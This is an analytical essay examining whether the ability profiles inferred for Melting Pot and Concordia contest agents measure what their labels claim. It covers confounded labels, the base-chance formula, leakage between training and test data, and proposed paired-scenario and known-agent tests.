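The estimates for visitor mode, convention following and reciprocity differ clearly between these entries, since none of the intervals in those rows overlap. Across the contest, convention-following estimates range from 0.35 to 0.73 and reciprocity estimates from 0.41 to 0.83. Tešić and colleagues found that some lower-scoring entries had significantly higher estimates for both abilities than some higher-scoring ones.

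The contest winner, Team 1, has the highest estimates for visitor mode, close to the maximum of 1, but its three entries have the three lowest reciprocity estimates of all 26. For the entry in the table, the formula predicts that visitor mode raises the score by 16% and that a demand for reciprocity halves it. The low reciprocity estimates fit the earlier finding that Team 1 did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the model doesn't include substrates, so it can't show whether reciprocity was the reason.

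Entries from the same team can also differ. Two of Team 1's entries have convention-following estimates of 0.61 and 0.44, and their intervals don't overlap. Team 2's estimates range from 0.35 to 0.56. An ability profile therefore describes a particular entry and may not represent the team's general approach.

The entries differ much less in their estimated teaching and forgiveness abilities. The intervals for these estimates are often around 0.3 wide, partly because few scenarios require either ability. All the forgiveness estimates lie between 0.64 and 0.82. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether the entries were equally forgiving or the contest tested forgiveness too rarely to reveal any differences.

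Tešić and colleagues also found no significant differences in time pressure among the entries they interpreted. Some differences are larger in the full set of estimates. For example, the interval for team_2_id_6 ends at 0.48, while the interval for another entry, team_4_id_15, starts at 0.49. For prosocial newcomers, some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates than the leaders, but many of these comparisons are uncertain because the intervals are wide.

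The base chance has the clearest link with contest scores and tends to be higher for higher-scoring entries. Its estimates range only from 0.74 to 0.85, but the formula raises them to the seventh power, so the expected score in a scenario that makes none of the seven demands ranges from 0.12 to 0.33.

Tešić and colleagues conclude that some leading entries succeeded through general competence rather than prosocial ability. They add that several entries trained by reinforcement learning had base chances about as high as that of the winner's hand-written rules, so these too may have specialised in scenarios where cooperation brought no extra reward. The evidence for specialisation is weaker than the evidence for general competence, because a team could get a high base chance either by deliberately optimising for undemanding scenarios or by building agents that were quick at collecting apples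 and claiming walls.

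## Whether an inferred ability is what its name says

A test has construct validity if it measures the property in its name. An arithmetic test full of long word problems may measure reading as much as arithmetic, and a child's score won't show which skill it reflects. Burden and colleagues complain that many AI benchmarks lack construct validity.

The same question applies to the ability profiles of the Melting Pot entries. An estimate called "reciprocity" comes from scores in scenarios that someone labelled as demanding reciprocity. The name is right only if entries that score well in those scenarios do so by reciprocating. A valid estimate should rise when an agent gets better at reciprocating, stay the same when it gets better at something else, and predict how well the agent will do with new partners who reciprocate.

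### Labels that always occur together

In the profiles that Tešić and colleagues inferred, "time pressure" also stands for partner choice and ostracism, which always occurred with it, so the scores fit all three names equally well. The contest's highest-scoring entry has an estimate of 0.39 for this ability. A developer who trusts the name "time pressure" would make the agents faster. If the ability were called "partner choice", the developer would instead teach them to pick better partners, and if it were called "ostracism", help them cope with exclusion.

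Teaching and sanctioning also share a label, which kept the name "teaching". "Sanctioning" would probably have been more accurate, because an agent could have punished a free rider but could hardly have taught partners that don't learn.

Tešić and colleagues admit that the labels are sparse and partly redundant, and they ask future contests to avoid duplicates. Most other pairs of labels have low correlations, which they take as a sign that the labels capture distinct aspects of cooperation. But a low correlation is weak evidence of this when a label is rare. Suppose that 3 of the 51 scenarios demand forgiveness, and that the tested agents are visitors in those three and in 22 others. The correlation between the two labels is only 0.25, yet no scenario demands forgiveness without visitor mode. The forgiveness estimate would then depend entirely on the model's assumption that the effects of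 two demands multiply.

### Demands chosen by their scores

The researchers tested whether each of the 13 distinct labels was associated with lower scores. Seven passed and six failed. Labels unrelated to difficulty would also split about evenly, so the result is little evidence that these labels mark difficulty. The six failures don't prove those labels wrong, though, because a demanding scenario can still produce high scores if it is easy in other ways.

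The filter also tends to remove abilities that most entries have. If nearly every entry were good at defending itself, scores might not fall in scenarios that require defence, and the filter would then remove the label. The profiles therefore reflect the entries' weaknesses more than their strengths.

Selecting demands this way also partly determines the conclusion. Each demand the researchers kept was associated with lower scores among the 18 stronger entries, so those entries were bound to score higher, on average, when that demand was absent. If the researchers had kept the other six demands instead, the same entries would have appeared to do better when a demand was present.

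Tešić and colleagues leave reversing the meaning of the discarded demands to future research, but this wouldn't always recover an ability. Reversing resident mode would add nothing, because a scenario in which the tested agents are not the majority is already a visitor scenario. Reversing flexibility would produce a demand for rigid behaviour, and it isn't obvious what prosocial ability that would require.

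### What a high base chance means

When a demand is absent, the model uses the base chance in place of the matching ability. Many of the labels are sparse, so most of the model's seven factors are usually the base chance.

If an entry gets the same expected score in every scenario, whatever the labels, the model can fit this only by setting the base chance and all seven abilities to the seventh root of the score. An entry that scores 0.12 everywhere gets a base chance of 0.74, and one that scores 0.33 everywhere gets 0.85. These are the two ends of the range found in the contest. The base chance therefore rises with the overall score even if an entry handles prosocial demands perfectly well.

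This weakens the inference that some leading entries won without prosocial ability, which Tešić and colleagues call plausible but not proven. The inference requires both a high base chance and scores that fall when a demand is present. The highest-scoring entry's expected score falls with demands for reciprocity and convention following, but rises in visitor mode.

The ability estimates have a related problem, which is that they can fall when an entry improves at something else. Let *R* be an entry's expected score in a scenario with no demands, and *V* its expected score when demand *j* is the only one. The model's formula then gives

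$$\rho = R^{1/7}, \qquad \theta_j = \frac{V}{\rho^6} = \frac{V}{R^{6/7}}.$$

Suppose an entry scores 0.2 both in scenarios that demand convention following and in scenarios that don't. Its estimated ability to follow conventions is 0.79. If its developers raise its score in the scenarios without that demand to 0.3 and change nothing else, the estimate drops to 0.56, although the agents follow conventions exactly as before.

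The next table uses the published estimates to calculate expected scores for four entries. The first row is the highest-scoring entry.

| Entry | Expected score with no demands | Convention-following estimate | Expected score with only that demand | Reciprocity estimate | Expected score with only that demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| team_1_id_3 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| team_3_id_12 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
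| team_5_id_8 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| team_4_id_17 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.23 |

The convention-following estimates range from 0.57 to 0.70, but the four entries have almost the same expected score in scenarios that demand convention following. They differ mainly in how well they do in scenarios that don't. For these four, the finding that some lower-scoring entries follow conventions better than the winner is therefore doubtful. The reciprocity result is more robust, because the winner also has the lowest expected score of the four in scenarios that demand reciprocity.

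It makes sense to measure ability relative to performance elsewhere because an agent that harvests slowly scores low in every scenario, even if it can reciprocate. The formula handles this case well, since halving all of an entry's scores lowers each estimate by only about 9%. It works badly when an entry has a special advantage in undemanding scenarios. For example, the winner's agents eliminated outsiders in the game Territory: Rooms and took their walls. If some of those scenarios carried none of the seven labels, the extra reward would have lowered the estimates of the agents' prosocial abilities.

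### Skill at one environment

An ability estimate may also reflect how good an entry is at one of the four games. Suppose an entry always scores 0.1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.3 in the other games, regardless of its partners. Ten of 40 scenarios use the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the only scenarios that demand reciprocity are five of those ten. The entry averages 0.1 in these five and 0.27 in the other 35. A model that matches these averages will estimate its reciprocity at about 0.31 and its base chance at 0.83, even though reciprocating partners made no difference to its score.

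The contest data suggest that the choice of game matters. The organisers' first measurement layout treated each game as a demand. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* gives low ability estimates for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Allelopathic Harvest for all the entries examined, but their estimates for Clean Up ranged from 1.28 to 2.22. In the organisers' flexible model for predicting scores, the three most important features were visitor mode, Clean Up and Territory.

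Some demands also seem closely tied to particular games. The descriptions of the public practice scenarios mention a prevailing convention only in Allelopathic Harvest, although the turn-taking groups in Clean Up might count as another. Among these scenarios, partners that reciprocate or retaliate appear only in Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the final scenarios followed the same pattern, low scores for convention following or reciprocity could partly reflect low scores in those games.

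Tešić and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, saying they had too little data to include substrates, and suggest that future models treat substrates as a source of bias. This would help only if each substrate had scenarios both with and without each demand. If every scenario in Allelopathic Harvest involved a convention and no other scenario did, no model could separate the ability to follow conventions from skill at growing berries.

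### Many results from few scenarios

For most entries, the model learned from 653 results. These came from only 51 scenarios, and the researchers didn't keep each scenario's results together when they set aside test data. If they split the results at random, about 13 of each scenario's 16 results would have gone into training. The chance that all 16 of a given scenario's results landed in the test data would be 0.2¹⁶, or roughly 1 in 150 billion.

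Labels can predict well in such a test even if they are meaningless. Seven yes-or-no labels allow 128 combinations, more than twice the number of scenarios. A flexible assessor could use the combination to identify a scenario, learn its average score, and then predict more results from it. The measurement layout is less able to memorise scenarios because it uses only one number per ability and the base chance, but its test was also easy because it used the same scenarios.

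The repeated results probably also make the ability estimates look too certain. The model treats all 653 results as independent, given the labels. But results from the same scenario share a map, partners and number of tested agents, so anything unusual about the scenario affects all of them. If half of the variation left unexplained by the labels were common to all results from a scenario, then with 12.8 training results per scenario, the variance of an average would be 1 + 11.8 × 0.5 = 6.9 times what the model assumes, and its margin of error about 2.6 times as wide.

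| | Published interval | Interval made 2.6 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Convention following, team_1_id_3 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.43–0.71 |
| Convention following, team_4_id_17 | 0.62–0.77 | 0.51–0.89 |
| Reciprocity, team_1_id_3 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.32–0.51 |
| Reciprocity, team_4_id_17 | 0.76–0.91 | 0.63–1.00 |

The share of one half is only an illustration, and the true correction could be smaller or larger. With a share of one half, the difference in reciprocity remains convincing, but the difference in convention following does not.

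### Comparing a profile with known rules

Anyone can read the hand-written rules of the team Marlshmallows to see which abilities its agents had. Those rules suggest that the team won the contest, which would make it Team 1 in the profiles, so the abilities inferred for Team 1 could be checked more directly.

Team 1's low reciprocity estimates fit the rules its agents followed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents ignored a partner's past behavior. In Clean Up, a cleaner did less cleaning when others did more, which is almost the opposite of reciprocity.

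The convention-following estimates fit less well. Neither the red-planting nor the green-planting version of the rules could switch to a group's convention, yet Team 1's three estimates are 0.57, 0.61 and 0.44, well within the range of the other entries. The gap between 0.61 and 0.44 could come from the two versions' colours and the mix of scenarios rather than a difference in ability.

The forgiveness estimates, about 0.8 for all three Team 1 entries, are harder to defend. They are among the highest in the contest, but the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes no rule that makes an agent resume cooperation when a partner does. The intervals are wide, so the true values under the model could be much lower. Even so, a developer who relied on the name "forgiveness" would believe that these agents forgive.

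### The Concordia contest

A later contest avoided some of these problems. The 2024 Concordia contest, which Smith and colleagues reported on in December 2025, tested agents built on language models in five text-based games. A language model acting as game master described the situation to each agent, read the agent's proposed action and determined the result.

In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. In Pub Coordination, friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one. Merchants bargain over fruit in Haggling, workers decide whether to strike in Labor Collective Action, and two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders in State Formation.

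The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent used the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the scaffold, the code that manages an agent's memory and decides what to ask the model.

The organisers rescaled scores using the lowest and highest results theoretically possible in each scenario. This makes a score easier to interpret than one that depends on which other agents took part. The average was 0.426, but it varied widely between scenarios and came close to 0.9 in one. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent.

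While designing the games, Smith and colleagues tagged each one with the abilities they expected it to require, so they could not have based the tags on where the agents failed. Most of the tags went with lower scores, as the organisers had predicted. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour each went with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the average agent's expected score. This is better evidence for the labels than the even split in the Melting Pot contest, because the organisers made the prediction first and it could have been wrong.

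However, the organisers listed the tags by game, so many of them still can't be separated.

| Tag | Reality Show | Pub Coordination | Haggling | Labor Collective Action | State Formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Negotiation | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Calculation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
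| Convention following | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Coordination | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hidden information | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Social networks | No | Yes | No | No | No |

If every scenario has the same tags as its game, then the tags for coordination, hidden information and social networks all appear only in Pub Coordination, so their effects can't be separated from each other or from the effect of that game. Similarly, the tag for convention following appears only in Reality Show, while the tag for persuasion appears in every game except Haggling. Five average scores can't determine eight separate effects, so the estimates would depend partly on the statistical model's prior assumptions.

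The contest's ability profiles have the same problem. Smith and colleagues used a measurement layout that included the tags, the five games, and whether the agents were residents or visitors. This goes further than the Melting Pot model, but adding the games can't separate a tag's effect from that of the only game it occurs in. Smith and colleagues also repeated the filter, keeping only tags that went with lower scores. Their finding that persuasion distinguishes the best agents from the baseline may therefore mean only that these agents did better outside Haggling.

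Scores also cannot confirm that an agent is persuasive in the organisers' sense, which is convincing others through reasoned argument while keeping a cooperative intent. One team described its agent as manipulating the reasoning of other agents by repeating their stated actions in altered form. If this works, it raises the agent's score in the scenarios tagged "persuasion".

An ability should also belong to the agent rather than depend on a particular set of partners. After the main evaluation, the five best entries and the baseline played each other. The entry that had ranked first, in2ai_megamind, came last by Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, and fourth of six by three other ranking methods. The entry that had ranked fourth, taehun_cgcal, came first by every method. How well an agent appeared to cooperate depended a good deal on its partners.

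Smith and colleagues caution that the agents may have been too specialised to the public scenarios, since some participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase. They also note that the language model sometimes produced nothing relevant, and that the final evaluation had only 14 held-out scenarios, all text-based.

The Concordia numbers provide little evidence about agents trained by reinforcement learning. A Concordia agent starts with what its language model has learned about bargaining and manners from text, while a Melting Pot agent learns from reward in the game it will play. All Concordia agents shared one small model, so a weakness of that model could look like a lack of persuasion in every entry. Several tags also concern conversation, which the Melting Pot contest didn't allow.

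The method carries over, since researchers can fix labels before a contest and use theoretical limits to rescale scores with any kind of agent. Coinciding labels also cause the same trouble in both contests. Two teams built agents that tried to detect copies of themselves or potential colluders, much as the Melting Pot winner had done, but this time they finished only 20th and 23rd by Elo rating out of 26, including the baseline.

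### Changing one demand at a time

A stronger test would use pairs of scenarios that differ in only one demand. Both scenarios use the same game, so general skill at it can't explain a difference in performance. The paired test for convention following described earlier is one example, and the Melting Pot contest's practice scenarios contain others. In Territory, the tested agents visit a population of aggressors in one scenario and an inactive population in another. In Clean Up, three scenarios differ only in the kind of reciprocating bot that visits.

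A drop in score within a pair doesn't by itself show that an agent lacks an ability, because some partners lower every agent's score. The comparison therefore needs a reference agent that lacks the ability. Suppose an agent in Territory earns 100 among passive neighbours and 70 among aggressors, while a reference agent that paints its walls but never defends them earns 80 and 40. The tested agent keeps 70% of its return and the reference agent 50%, so the tested agent probably defends its walls.

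Crossing two demands also tests whether abilities should be multiplied. If an agent scores 0.32 with neither demand and 0.16 with either one alone, the multiplicative model predicts 0.08 with both. A score of 0.16 with both would suggest that a single skill, such as watching what others do, meets both demands.

Testing every combination of seven demands would take 128 scenarios per game, but a standard method from experimental design needs only eight. Each demand is present in four of them. For any two demands, two scenarios contain both, two contain only the first, two contain only the second, and two contain neither. Four games would therefore need 32 scenarios, fewer than the contest used. However, an interaction between two demands can look like the effect of a third. Using sixteen scenarios per game would remove this particular confusion. Some combinations may also be impossible to build,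 so designers would have to check the combinations for each game.

### Agents with known abilities

Researchers can also test the method on agents whose abilities they already know. Burden and colleagues used 30 simulated agents because real agents with specified levels of many abilities would have been extremely difficult to create. Besides the "fraudsters" and the agents with a single weakness, they included agents that showed the ability only in some contexts and reference agents, such as a perfect agent. Melting Pot makes it easier to build real agents with known abilities, since researchers can write the agents' rules by hand.

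In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents of another contest entry, by the team monkey_king, sought cooperation but switched to defection after repeated defections by others, with the limit set at five. They tolerated some defection before reciprocating, but had no rule for forgiving it. A researcher could start from these agents and write a second version that differs only in returning to cooperation when its partners do. The forgiveness estimate should be higher for the second version, and the other estimates should stay the same. If the estimate for time pressure or visitor mode also changes, the model is not separating the abilities properly.

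The test should include an agent that only appears to forgive, such as a version that resumes cooperating after ten interactions whatever its partners do. If this agent gets the same forgiveness estimate as the version that forgives, the scenarios need partners that never stop defecting. The test should also include an agent that reciprocates in Clean Up but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The current model would give this agent a single reciprocity estimate, which would be wrong for both games.

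### Predicting new scenarios and checking behaviour

A fair test of prediction would hide all 16 results from a scenario together. Hiding an entire game, such as Territory, would be an even harder test, because a profile inferred from Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Allelopathic Harvest would have to predict which Territory scenarios are difficult for an entry.

Researchers can test whether the labels carry useful information about difficulty by shuffling them. They reassign the sets of labels at random among the scenarios of each game, fit the model again and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. If the real labels predict hidden scenarios no better than the shuffled ones, they carry no such information. If they predict better, they mark something real, but their names could still be wrong.

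To check the names, someone has to look at what the agents do. Two or more people could watch recordings without knowing the entry, its score or the scenario's labels, and note, for example, whether an agent started cleaning again after its partner did. If their notes agree with each other and with the ability estimates, the name is probably right. The game's software can count simpler events, such as cleaning, planting and zapping.

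Smith and colleagues had a language model read the agents' records and rate each agent from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness and empathy. Higher ratings went with higher scores. This may be because fair and empathetic agents did better, or because the model gave higher ratings when the record showed a successful deal. But the model praised the interpersonal skills of a fruit buyer who never reached a deal, so its judgements didn't always match the outcome. Hiding the outcome from the model and comparing its ratings with people's would help show which explanation is right.

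Some of these checks need no new episodes. Tešić and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could hide whole scenarios, shuffle the labels, and compare scores with and without each demand within a single game.
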